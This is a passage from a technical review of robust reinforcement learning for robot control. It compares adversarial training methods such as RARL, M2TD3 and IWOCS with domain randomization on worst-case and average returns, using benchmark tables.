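RARL still requires someone to choose the body parts and force limits. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, removed that step by letting the adversary interfere with the policy's actions. They defined two versions, both named after the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. If a is the policy's action and ā the adversary's, the body executes

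$$\text{NR-MDP:}\quad (1-w)\,a+w\,\bar a$$

$$\text{PR-MDP:}\quad \begin{cases}a & \text{with probability } 1-p\\ \bar a & \text{with probability } p\end{cases}$$

NR stands for "noisy action robust" and PR for "probabilistic action robust". The paper writes α for both w and p. Suppose the policy commands a torque of 1, the adversary commands −1, and w and p are both 0.1. Under NR-MDP, the motor delivers 0.8 at every step. Under PR-MDP, it delivers 1 on about nine steps in ten and −1 on the rest. The average torque is the same, but NR-MDP resembles a weaker motor or a heavier body, and PR-MDP an occasional shove.

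The designer sets a single number instead of a list of parameter ranges. That number still implies an uncertainty set. Tessler and colleagues prove that PR-MDP is a special case of the classical worst-case problem with a rectangular uncertainty set, so the adversary can choose afresh in each state, as a dynamic adversary does. But when an adversary can only interfere with actions, as here, the set may not include a given change in mass or friction.

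The researchers tested both versions by adding them to DDPG, an algorithm that learns a single action for each state. They tuned the settings on the hopper, with five training runs per setting, and scored the policies on masses not used in training. PR-MDP did best with p between 0.10 and 0.15. NR-MDP often did well too, but small changes in its settings could change its results radically. PR-MDP did better on the hopper, although NR-MDP resembles a change in mass more closely.

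On most of the other tasks, both versions beat plain DDPG, even without disturbances. PR-MDP did worse than DDPG at balancing a pole on a cart, perhaps because an adversary with p = 0.1 was too strong for that task. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which proposes a rival method, also tested PR-MDP and found that it lacked robustness. As with RARL, the original comparison had no baseline trained on randomized dynamics.

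### One adversary, several adversaries or random dynamics

Vinitsky and colleagues supplied that baseline. Their own method, RAP (Robustness via Adversary Populations), trains a policy against n adversaries:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\phi_1,\ldots,\phi_n}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\pi,\phi_i)$$

Here J(π, φ_i) is the policy's expected return against adversary i. At the start of each episode, the program picks one adversary at random. The policy learns from every episode, while each adversary learns only from the episodes it took part in. With n = 1, the method is ordinary adversarial training.

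The adversaries work much as they do in NR-MDP. The policy's actions lie between −1 and 1, and the active adversary can shift them by at most 0.25 in either direction. All methods use PPO as the base algorithm.

The table gives the mean return over ten training runs for the two sets of tests described earlier. The first set uses masses and frictions from the randomized policy's training range, which on the hopper ran from 0.7 to 1.3 times the default for both. The second set has eight held-out tests with uneven friction across the body.

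| Body and tests | PPO | Randomization | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, training range | 1,182 | **2,662** | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | **1,636** | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-cheetah, training range | 5,659 | 3,864 | 5,593 | 5,912 | **6,323** |
| Half-cheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | **6,406** |
| Ant, training range | 6,336 | **6,743** | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |
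| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | **3,613** | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

In the first set of tests, a single adversary added little over plain PPO and slightly lowered the hopper's score. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL did better in its original tests because its designers chose by hand where the forces would act. But on the held-out tests, even a single adversary nearly doubled the hopper's return.

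The researchers used scores on the first test set to choose every method's settings, but only the randomized policy had trained on that set's masses and frictions. On the held-out tests, which did not exactly match its training conditions, randomization's lead over three adversaries shrank from 623 points to 38 on the hopper but stayed above 300 on the ant. On the half-cheetah, randomization came last even when the test conditions matched its training exactly, and it became the most robust method only with a different friction range.

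Randomization and training with three adversaries nearly tied on average across the eight hopper tests, but their scores on individual tests differed widely. Adversarial training did better on five tests, averaging about 2,190 against about 1,610 for randomization. On the other three, it fell to about 600, barely above plain PPO, while randomization scored about 1,680. Randomization therefore had by far the better worst case, even though it maximises the mean.

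The hopper's foot probably has high friction in the three bad tests and low friction in the other five. This assumes that the paper's results table swaps the labels of its last two rows, which it lists out of order. Since the hopper touches the floor with its foot, the eight tests may amount to only two conditions, and the average then depends on how often each one appears. With six low-friction tests and two high-friction ones, three adversaries would have led by about 170 points.

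Randomization scored highest on all eight ant tests and lowest on all eight half-cheetah tests. A single adversary hardly changed the half-cheetah's average return, but it raised the return on PPO's worst test from 4,400 to 5,110. Worst-case training is meant to have this effect, but PPO's results on that test varied so much between runs that chance could explain the difference.

### Overfitting to one opponent

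Vinitsky and colleagues use the example of a robot walking east in a crosswind to explain the weakness of a single adversary. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops or turns. A more random adversary doesn't solve the problem, because gusts that change direction at every step largely cancel out. The robot needs to learn that a strong wind may blow steadily from either side, and one standard adversary network cannot represent both possibilities.

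To check for such overfitting, the researchers paired policies with adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against one adversary earned high returns against it but did very badly against those from other runs, although all the adversaries had the same powers. Policies trained against three adversaries held up against the unfamiliar ones.

The swaps also show that a high return at the end of adversarial training is weak evidence of robustness. The policy may only have adapted to its particular opponent, or the opponent may be weak. Weak opponents could explain part of the swap result for groups of three, but those policies also did better when masses and frictions changed.

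On the hopper's held-out tests, returns rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then tended to fall as more were added. Vinitsky and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant, so each adversary in a larger group had less data to learn from. They tried up to 11 adversaries, at which point their machines ran out of memory.

It is uncertain why groups of adversaries help. In some games, such as rock paper scissors, the best strategy is to choose at random among several fixed plans. Tessler and colleagues proved that NR-MDP can be such a game, so a group may help by approximating the random choice. It may also help simply because a larger group is more likely to contain one strong opponent.

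*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) instead varies the strength of a single opponent, from acting at random to choosing perfectly. A random opponent makes training easier but the policy less robust. When the policy and the opponent both choose perfectly, the resulting equilibrium gives the most robust policy but is hard to find. The paper's curriculum trains the policy with the opponent's strength between these extremes.

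### Opponents that make the task impossible

If an adversary can create conditions in which no policy succeeds, it will learn to do so, and the policy will learn nothing useful. Narrower limits on the adversary prevent this, but limits that are too narrow exclude conditions the robot may meet. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) try to find the right limits automatically in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*.

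They illustrate the problem with a robot that has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets, one of which is locked. Suppose success earns 1 point, a failed attempt loses 1 point and staying put earns 0. An unrestricted adversary always puts the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns never to try. If the bowl's location is random, trying earns a third of a point on average, so the robot learns to try. Worst-case training therefore fails if even one condition is impossible, while randomization fails only if impossible conditions carry enough weight in the average.

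The method, called FARR, counts a condition ξ as feasible if some policy can earn at least a return of λ under it. The designer chooses λ. The game then uses the payoff

$$U^{\lambda}(\pi,\xi)=\begin{cases}C & \text{if } \max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\xi)<\lambda\\ J(\pi,\xi) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The policy maximises this payoff and the adversary minimises it. C is a large positive number, so the adversary receives a large penalty whenever it picks an impossible condition. To estimate which conditions are feasible, the program trains a separate policy on each candidate condition, which takes a lot of computation. It still generates new conditions by random search.

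Lanier and colleagues compared FARR with ordinary worst-case training, domain randomization and a method based on regret, the gap between a policy's return and the best achievable return. They scored each method by its worst return over the feasible conditions.

In the first task, a character on a small platform surrounded by lava had to find a hidden goal. It lost 1 point for each step without reaching the goal, for up to 20 steps, and 15 points for stepping into lava, which ended the episode. The adversary could place the goal in the lava. With ordinary worst-case training, the character learned to jump in at once, since an unsuccessful search would have lost it more points. It learned to do the same with randomization, because most of the possible goal positions were in the lava. With FARR, it learned to search the platform.

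The other tasks used the half-cheetah, the hopper and a two-legged walker. The adversary chose the distribution of horizontal pushes on the torso, and some distributions made progress almost impossible. Ordinary worst-case training failed to learn on any of the three bodies. FARR reached a high worst-case return at all three thresholds used for each body, while randomization did well only in some cases, such as the hopper with λ = 600, the highest threshold used for that body. A high threshold excludes more of the harsh conditions, so the remaining worst case is milder and closer to the average that randomization optimizes.

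This comparison may overstate the benefit of adversaries in general. The randomized policy trained on the full range, including impossible conditions, while FARR received the threshold that also defined the test. Lanier and colleagues did not test randomization restricted to feasible conditions, so it is unclear whether the gain came from the adversary or from leaving out the impossible ones. The comparison also used pushes, whereas the tests by Vinitsky and colleagues changed masses and frictions.

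### Adding risk aversion to both players

Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, combined an adversary with a policy that avoids risk. Their base algorithm estimates a value Q for each action, the return that should follow from it. The network makes ten such estimates, each trained on a different sample of the data, and the researchers use the variance among them as the measure of risk. The two players then rank actions by

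$$\hat Q_{\text{policy}}=Q-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(Q),\qquad \hat Q_{\text{adversary}}=Q+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(Q)$$

with λ = 0.1, so the policy avoids actions on which the estimates disagree and the adversary seeks them out. This differs from CVaR, which averages the lowest returns. Ten estimates can agree that an action is bad, and then their variance is low.

The policy drove a car around a simulated speedway, alone for the first 550,000 steps. After that, the adversary controlled the car for one step after every ten of the policy's. When the adversary was introduced earlier, the policy earned no reward. EPOpt similarly became unstable when it started with a small α.

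The car received a 2.5-point penalty when it got stuck or took damage. The table shows the penalties per episode, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Training | No disturbance | Random actions | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate, no disturbance | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ten estimates, no disturbance | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Random actions, risk-averse | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
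| Adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Adversary, risk-averse | **−0.08** | **−0.1** | **−0.1** |

Without risk aversion, the policy trained against an adversary incurred half the penalties of the one trained on random actions, even when the test disturbances were random, but it did worse when nothing disturbed the car. Risk aversion helped the randomly trained policy against random disturbances but hardly at all against an adversary. The policy trained with both an adversary and risk aversion did best in every test.

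Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to the rarity of crashes. Forcing a car into a wall takes several deliberate actions in the same direction, and random actions rarely produce such a sequence. But "random" here means a random control action at every eleventh step. The study had no policy trained on randomized vehicle mass or tyre friction, so its results support choosing disturbances deliberately but don't show that an adversary beats domain randomization. It is also unclear whether the adversary in the last column was new to the policies, which matters because of what Vinitsky and colleagues found when they swapped opponents.

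### Attacking only at vulnerable moments

More recently, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, some with an adversary and others with randomization, in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*. Both methods could disturb the robot's sensor readings, actions, joint torques and motor control settings, within the same limits. The comparison therefore comes closer than the earlier ones to isolating the effect of how disturbances are chosen during training.

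The adversary decides at each step whether to attack and receives a penalty for every attack. It rarely attacked on flat ground but did so when the robot was about to climb stairs. In simulation, policies trained with randomization succeeded in 94.4 percent of trials under random disturbances and in none under the learned attacks. Adversarially trained policies succeeded in 97.4 percent of trials under random disturbances and 95.7 percent under the learned attacks.

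An adversary that attacked all the time produced overly cautious policies. In tests without disturbances, these policies came to perform worse than the randomized policy as the attacks in training grew stronger. Too few attacks also hurt, because they gave the policy little to learn from. The penalty per attack needs tuning, as does the force limit in RARL.

Zhang and colleagues tested each policy on the real robot in 20 trials on each of five terrains. The randomized policy completed 64 of its 100 trials and the adversarially trained one completed 90. Adversarial training started from an already trained policy, so the extra training could explain part of the lead unless the randomized policy had as much. The attacks also included false sensor readings, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better handling of changed dynamics.

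The two methods can also work together. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which learned attacks defeated policies trained with randomization, and adversarial training then made those policies more robust. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, lists randomization as a remedy for every kind of mismatch between simulator and robot, and adversarial training as a remedy for mismatches in actuation, perception and dynamics.

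## Who wins on average, and who in the worst case, when the range is known?

When policies are trained and tested on the same range of dynamics, domain randomization usually has the better average score and worst-case training the better worst-case score. Vinitsky and colleagues could not settle this, because only their randomized policies had trained on the masses and frictions used in the test. In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) trained both kinds of policy on the same range. Their worst-case method, M2TD3 (max-min TD3), had the better worst-case score in 13 of 19 tasks, and randomization had the better average score in 13 of 19. A second group later repeated part of the comparison and got nearly the same result.

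### How M2TD3 searches for the worst dynamics

TD3 trains a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates the return Q(s, a) that should follow from action a in state s. The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic rates higher. An ordinary critic has no input for friction or mass, so under randomization it learns a blend over all the dynamics it has seen. M2TD3 adds the dynamics parameters ξ as a third input:

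$$Q(s,a,\xi)=r_{\xi}(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',\pi(s'),\xi)\big]$$

Here s′ is the next state. The same ξ appears on both sides, so the estimate assumes the dynamics stay fixed until the episode ends. The policy does not receive ξ, which nobody would know on a real robot.

With this critic, the program can look for bad dynamics without running new episodes. It computes how the estimate would change if friction or mass changed slightly, and moves ξ in the direction that lowers it. M2TD3 keeps five candidates for the worst ξ, and each policy update works as follows:

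1. Draw a batch of states from stored experience and estimate the value of the policy's actions under each candidate.
2. Pick the candidate with the lowest average estimate.
3. Change the policy so that the estimate under this candidate rises.
4. Move the candidate so that the estimate falls.
5. Replace any candidate that lies too close to another, or that has rarely been the worst, with a random point in the range.

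For the first 100,000 steps, the program draws the dynamics of the training episodes from the whole range. After that, it draws them from around the candidates, with a spread that shrinks during the first half of training. The critic needs experience from the whole range to locate the worst case, while the policy needs experience close to it.

Keeping several candidates greatly improves the worst-case return. When Tanabe and colleagues varied the mass of a pole balanced on a cart, that return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. A single candidate can get stuck at a point that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall, and the policy then learns to handle little beyond that neighbourhood. Vinitsky and colleagues observed a similar problem, in which the policy overfit to one opponent.

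### M2TD3 against randomization

Tanabe and colleagues built their 19 tasks from six simulated bodies and varied one, two or three parameters in each. They trained ten policies per method for 2, 4 or 5 million steps, depending on the number of parameters. They tested each policy at ten evenly spaced values per parameter, with 30 episodes at each grid point. The table shows seven of the tasks.

| Body and varied parameters | Worst case, M2TD3 | Worst case, randomization | Average, M2TD3 | Average, randomization |
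|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on cart: pole mass | **822** | 318 | **966** | 932 |
| Ant: torso mass, one leg mass | **4,130** | 1,640 | 5,440 | **6,320** |
| Walker: friction, two masses | **1,940** | 1,320 | 4,270 | **4,480** |
| Half-cheetah: friction 0.1–4.0 | 3,140 | **3,190** | 3,890 | **5,930** |
| Half-cheetah: friction 0.1–3.0 | 5,270 | **6,760** | 6,000 | **8,110** |
| Hopper: friction 0.1–3.0 | **621** | 528 | **2,680** | 2,570 |
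| Hopper: friction 0.1–2.0 | 2,880 | **3,420** | 2,960 | **3,440** |

In the pole task, the randomized policy balanced poles over a wide range of masses but did badly with the lightest ones. Its average was still good because the lightest poles have little effect on it.

Lowering the top of the hopper's friction range from 3 to 2 reversed the worst-case ranking. In the narrower range, the randomized policy's worst case was within 20 points of its average, which left little for worst-case training to improve. Even plain TD3, trained only at a friction of 1, had a worst case of 2,840, about the same as M2TD3. Tanabe and colleagues count this as a limitation of their method. M2TD3 optimizes for the worst case, but this is harder than optimizing the average and can produce a mediocre policy. When returns hardly vary across the range, randomization raises the worst case along with the average.

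### RARL with a new opponent and a new base algorithm

In the original RARL, the opponent applied forces to the body. For this comparison, Tanabe and colleagues let the opponent set the dynamics parameters instead, which gave RARL the same uncertainty set as the other methods. They also replaced TRPO with DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, while domain randomization used TD3 itself.

On the ant with a varied torso mass, this version of RARL had an average return of −820, while plain TD3, with no robust training, averaged 2,760. A policy with such a low average return has failed to learn the task, so its low worst-case score is little evidence about robustness.

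Tanabe and colleagues blame the way RARL alternates between its two players. They use a small game to show how alternation can fail. One player chooses x to maximise the following function, and the other chooses y to minimise it:

$$f(x,y)=y^2-x^2+4xy$$

The best reply to y is x = 2y, and the best reply to x is y = −2x. If the players alternate best replies from y = 1, they move to x = 2, y = −4, x = −8, y = 16 and so on, away from the solution at x = y = 0. If both take small steps at the same time, as in M2TD3, they spiral in towards the solution. RARL stops each round well before either player reaches a full best reply, so it need not diverge like this. But its critic has no information about the current dynamics, so it cannot account for the changes in the task that the opponent causes.

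A version of M2TD3 built on DDPG supports this explanation, because it had a higher worst-case score than RARL on all 19 tasks with the same base algorithm. It also raises a doubt about the main comparison, because the result against randomization depends on the base algorithm. Against randomization on TD3, the TD3 version of M2TD3 had the higher worst-case score on 13 of the 19 tasks, and the DDPG version on only 7. Tanabe and colleagues did not run randomization on DDPG, so the two methods can't be compared on that algorithm.

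They also tested RARL on its original base, TRPO. This version did better than the DDPG version on 11 tasks and worse on 8, and it remained far behind M2TD3 on nearly all. Its worst-case score beat randomization's only on the ant with three varied masses, at −32 against −320. Its average there was 128, against 3,620 for randomization, so the ant probably avoided very low scores by hardly moving. TRPO learns only from fresh episodes and usually needs more of them than TD3 does, so a budget of a few million steps puts it at a disadvantage.

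### The same contest in a standard suite

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS) removes the mismatch in base algorithms, because Zouitine and colleagues built all five of its methods on TD3 with identical networks. The methods are plain TD3, domain randomization, M2TD3, RARL and NR-MDP, in which the opponent blends its own action into the policy's. The suite has six tasks with one to three varied parameters, and it also offers RARL-style sets of disturbing forces. The published comparison uses the hardest version of five tasks, with three varied parameters each. The parameter ranges come from Tanabe and colleagues.

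| Body | First parameter | Second parameter | Third parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | torso mass 0.1–3.0 (0.33) | front left leg mass 0.01–3.0 (0.04) | front right leg mass 0.01–3.0 (0.06) |
| Half-cheetah | friction 0.1–4.0 (0.4) | torso mass 0.1–7.0 (6.36) | back thigh mass 0.1–3.0 (1.53) |
| Hopper | friction 0.1–3.0 (1.00) | torso mass 0.1–3.0 (3.53) | thigh mass 0.1–4.0 (3.93) |
| Humanoid | torso mass 0.1–16.0 (8.32) | right foot mass 0.1–5.0 (1.77) | left thigh mass 0.1–8.0 (4.53) |
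| Walker | friction 0.1–4.0 (0.7) | torso mass 0.1–5.0 (3.53) | thigh mass 0.1–6.0 (3.93) |

The nominal values are in brackets. The humanoid starts on its back and has to stand up, while the other bodies have to move forward. These ranges are much wider than the ones Vinitsky and colleagues used on the hopper. The ant's front left leg can weigh 75 times its default. The hopper's nominal torso mass lies outside the test range, so plain TD3 has never trained on any torso mass in the hopper test.

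Each method trained for five million steps in ten separate runs. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) reports the same baseline scores and describes the test grid, which has ten values per parameter, for a total of 1,000 combinations. Each policy ran for five episodes at each combination.

Returns differ in scale from body to body, so the suite converts a method's return v into a normalized score:

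$$\text{score}=\frac{v-v_{\text{TD3}}}{\left|v_{\text{M2TD3}}-v_{\text{TD3}}\right|}$$

Plain TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. A score of 0.5 means that a method improved on TD3 half as much as M2TD3 did. The worst-case scores were as follows:

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | **1.00** | 1.00 | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** |
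| Randomization | 0.06 | **1.07** | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| RARL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NR-MDP | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.31 | −2.22 | −0.04 | −0.58 |

The order changes for the average over the whole grid:

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization | **1.65** | **2.31** | **2.08** | **1.15** | **1.22** | **1.68** |
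| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RARL | 0.69 | −1.30 | −0.99 | 0.47 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | 0.44 | −0.58 | −0.85 | −0.83 | −1.08 | −0.58 |

The ant shows the tradeoff most clearly. Randomization had an average raw return of 7,501 over the grid but only 20 at its worst point, while M2TD3 averaged 5,577 with a worst case of 2,323. Randomization is the better choice for someone who expects any mix of masses, unless even a single failure would be unacceptable and M2TD3's higher worst case matters more.

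RARL did better than TD3 in the worst case on every body, yet worse on average on three of the five. In the worst case it also beat randomization on the ant and the humanoid. (The paper's text names the other three bodies as RARL's successes, which contradicts its own table.)

Both studies found the same worst-case ranking of M2TD3 and randomization on the five tasks they share, but the returns often differed widely. M2TD3's worst-case return on the ant task was 100 for Tanabe and colleagues and 2,323 in RRLS, perhaps because the two groups used different versions of the simulated bodies. The ranking seems less sensitive to such changes than the returns are.

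### What the normalized score hides

The size of one normalized point depends on the gap between TD3 and M2TD3. In the worst-case table, one point is 2,578 units of return on the half-cheetah but only 204 on the hopper. Randomization's score of 0.86 on the hopper is therefore only 29 units of return below M2TD3's.

A small gap between M2TD3 and TD3 on one task can also dominate the mean over tasks. On the humanoid, M2TD3's worst case was 11 percent better than TD3's, and NR-MDP's was 25 percent worse. Dividing NR-MDP's shortfall by that small gap gives a score of −2.22, which accounts for about three quarters of its total deficit across tasks. Without the humanoid, NR-MDP's mean would be −0.18 instead of −0.58.

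The same caution applies to randomization's average of 1.68, which does not mean that its returns were 68 percent higher than M2TD3's. Its raw returns were higher by 54 percent on the half-cheetah, 41 percent on the hopper and 34 percent on the ant, but by only 7 percent on the walker and 1 percent on the humanoid.

NR-MDP is also at a disadvantage because its opponent can only alter actions, so the policy trains only at nominal masses and frictions but is tested on varied ones. Its low score is evidence that training against this kind of opponent does not replace training with widely varied masses, but it is weaker evidence about adversarial training in general.

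The tables contain no method that optimises CVaR. EPOpt could run on the suite, since it needs only a simulator whose parameters can change between episodes, but Zouitine and colleagues implemented only two-player methods and randomization. The closest method with published results on these tasks is SoftM2TD3, a variant of M2TD3 from the 2022 paper. It replaces the single worst candidate with a weighted average of all five, giving more weight to those that have most often been the worst. Its worst-case score was higher than M2TD3's on 9 of the 19 tasks and lower on 10, so the softer objective did little harm. This is weak evidence for CVaR training, which also averages over bad outcomes, but SoftM2TD3 has no fixed fraction α and ranks candidates by the critic's estimates instead of by actual returns.

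### Why the half-cheetah is different

On the half-cheetah, randomization scored slightly higher than M2TD3 in the worst case, but Zouitine and colleagues do not consider the difference statistically significant. They suggest that the half-cheetah is naturally well balanced even when mass and friction change, so it does not need a cautious estimate of returns. They add that Moskovitz and colleagues found something similar for it in 2021.

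Changes in dynamics do affect the half-cheetah's performance, however. Plain TD3 averaged 2,351 over the grid and fell to −546 at the worst point. If the explanation is right, one way of running must suit nearly all the conditions, so a policy can do well in the hard ones with little loss in the easy ones.

Results from Tanabe and colleagues suggest a different cause, the difficulty of the search. During M2TD3's training on the half-cheetah, the worst friction kept switching between values near 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0, so the policy trained against several weak spots in turn. SoftM2TD3, which trains against a blend of them, had a better worst case than randomization on all three half-cheetah tasks with the full ranges. With three varied parameters, its worst-case score was 1,530, compared with 1,090 for randomization and 930 for M2TD3. Focusing training on bad conditions therefore seems to help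 on the half-cheetah too when the optimisation is easier.

The robot's body alone cannot explain the ranking, because domain randomization gave opposite results on the half-cheetah in two studies. It did worse than plain PPO in the tests by Vinitsky and colleagues, but in RRLS its average score was more than twice that of plain TD3. The studies used different base algorithms and friction ranges, and either could account for the reversal.

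### Static and dynamic adversaries

All the tests so far use fixed dynamics, but some of the methods train against a dynamic adversary. The static and dynamic problems coincide when the uncertainty set is rectangular. In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) attribute this to a result Iyengar proved in 2005.

A policy without memory always responds to the same state in the same way. Against such a policy, a dynamic adversary that meets the same state and action twice faces the same decision, so it loses nothing by making the same choice both times. Its best strategy is therefore a fixed table that lists one choice of dynamics for each state and action. A rectangular set contains every such table, so a static adversary can pick that table at the start of the episode and do just as much damage.

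Sets built from physical parameters such as mass are not rectangular, and training against a dynamic adversary can then make a policy too cautious. An invented example shows the cost. A robot's stride consists of a lift and a landing, and its leg is either heavy or light. A brisk policy earns the following returns:

| Leg | Lift | Landing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Light | 50 | 20 | 70 |

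A cautious policy scores 25 in each phase with either leg, for a total of 50. The brisk policy scores 70 with any real leg, whose weight stays the same in both phases. But a dynamic adversary makes the leg heavy for the lift and light for the landing, which lowers the brisk policy's score to 40. Training against that adversary therefore selects the cautious policy, which scores 20 points lower than the brisk policy in a test with fixed dynamics.

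Tanabe and colleagues came close to testing this effect in isolation. They compared the DDPG version of their method with M3DDPG, which they adapted from work on several interacting agents. Its critic follows a slightly different equation:

$$Q(s,a,\xi)=r_{\xi}(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\xi'}Q(s',\pi(s'),\xi')\Big]$$

The minimum lets the dynamics change for the worse after each step. In tests with fixed dynamics, the version without the minimum had the better worst case on 17 of 19 tasks. On the half-cheetah with varied friction, it scored 2,240, compared with −130 for M3DDPG, which uses the minimum. The minimum may not explain all of the difference, because M3DDPG has a single opponent and the other method keeps several candidates.

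RRLS reports a case of the opposite mismatch, in which a policy does well against its own adversary and badly on the grid. The half-cheetah policy trained with NR-MDP scored 10,990 against its training adversary. On the grid of fixed masses and frictions, it averaged 1,389 and scored −819 at the worst point.

Another limit of Iyengar's result is that it covers only policies without memory, which are generally not the best against a static adversary. A policy with memory, like the one Peng and colleagues trained, can adapt to the dynamics it encounters. None of the policies in the RRLS tables has memory, so the tables show how well a single fixed response can do.

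### An opponent with a speed limit

Real dynamics often drift, as when a joint wears or a rod stretches. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues built their time-constrained problem around this middle case. Their adversary may change the parameters at every step, but only by a small distance L:

$$\lVert\xi_{t+1}-\xi_t\rVert\le L$$

They rescaled every parameter range to run from 0 to 1 and set L, the limit on change per step, to 0.001, so crossing the full range of one parameter takes 1,000 steps. They then trained RARL and M2TD3 with this limit. For the test with drifting dynamics, they trained a new adversary under the same limit against each finished policy for five million steps. They also ran every policy on the RRLS grid. The table gives mean normalized scores over the five bodies.

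| Training | Slow adversary | Fixed dynamics, worst case | Fixed dynamics, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3 with speed limit | **2.90** | **1.02** | **2.91** |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| RARL with speed limit | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |

The two RARL rows show how much an overly powerful opponent hurts performance. Limiting how fast the opponent could change the dynamics raised the worst-case score on fixed dynamics from 0.33 to 0.92 and the average from −0.30 to 1.53. M2TD3's gain is harder to interpret, because M2TD3 already held the dynamics fixed within each training episode. With the speed limit, its policies trained on drifting dynamics, and their average score rose above domain randomization's with no loss in the mean worst case.

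That mean includes a failure on the ant, where M2TD3 with a speed limit had a worst-case score of −0.06, no better than plain TD3. Better results on the half-cheetah, humanoid, hopper and walker raised the mean.

Randomization beat ordinary M2TD3 against the slow adversary, although the test is meant to measure worst-case performance. The mean scores in the first and last columns differ by at most 0.22 for every method in the paper, which suggests why. An adversary this slow probably cannot get far from its starting point until well into the episode, so the result depends mostly on the starting dynamics, and the test favors a good average more than a good worst case.

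Zouitine and colleagues also let some policies observe the current parameters. M2TD3 policies that did so and trained with the speed limit had the highest average of all on fixed dynamics, 3.12, but a worst-case score of only 0.39. Other policies trained with the speed limit received the previous state and action instead, from which they might infer the parameters. This lowered M2TD3's scores in all three tests and raised RARL's in two.

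### One fixed worst case at a time

If the test keeps the dynamics fixed, training could do the same. This is the idea behind IWOCS (incremental worst-case search), the method that Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson propose. It replaces the game between two players with a series of ordinary training runs:

1. Train a default policy with domain randomization.
2. Search the range for the dynamics under which the current policy does worst.
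3. Train a new policy with SAC on those dynamics alone.
4. Combine the policies. In each state, the program uses the one whose critic predicts the lowest return, which amounts to assuming the worst dynamics found so far.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the search finds nothing worse than expected.

A critic's estimates are unreliable in states that its policy never visited. IWOCS therefore trains a predictor of the next state along with each policy and ignores the policy wherever the prediction error is large. If no specialised policy remains, it uses the default policy. IWOCS trains for the same total number of steps as M2TD3, but takes roughly twice as long to run as SAC alone.

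On 11 tasks with two or three varied parameters, the mean worst-case score was 1.88, on a scale where M2TD3 again scores 1. It rose to 2.04 when an exhaustive grid search replaced the faster search in step 2. Randomization scored 0.70. Zouitine and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the 2022 paper, where those methods ran on TD3 or DDPG.

The hopper accounts for most of the lead. The grid-search version scored 6.52 and 4.94 on the two hopper tasks, and without them its mean falls from 2.04 to 1.22. SAC seems to suit the hopper unusually well. Zouitine and colleagues report that plain SAC, trained only on nominal dynamics, had a worst case of 1,400 on the hopper with two varied parameters, compared with 533 for M2TD3.

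Their record of the separate rounds shows that in all ten runs on that hopper task, the default policy already had a worst case of 3,350, and the later rounds did not improve it. The whole gain over M2TD3 there came from domain randomization, apparently on SAC, with less than half of the training steps. Randomization on TD3 had scored 468 on the same task. The search did raise the worst case on the half-cheetah, from 1,570 to about 3,020, and on the walker, from 3,770 to about 4,100.

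IWOCS also had a higher average score than randomization on 9 of the 11 tasks, though normalization makes some of the gains look larger than they are. On the humanoid with three varied parameters, it scored 7.75 because the returns of TD3 and M2TD3 were so close together, but its own return was about 50 percent above M2TD3's.

The ant was the exception on both measures. IWOCS reached worst-case scores of −0.27 and 0.43 on the two ant tasks, and randomization had the better average on both. The researchers suspect that the worst dynamics found there, with masses close to zero, make the ant move so chaotically that SAC learns little. Training on one fixed worst case works only if a policy can still learn the task under those dynamics.

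## What happens when safety limits are scored as well as reward?

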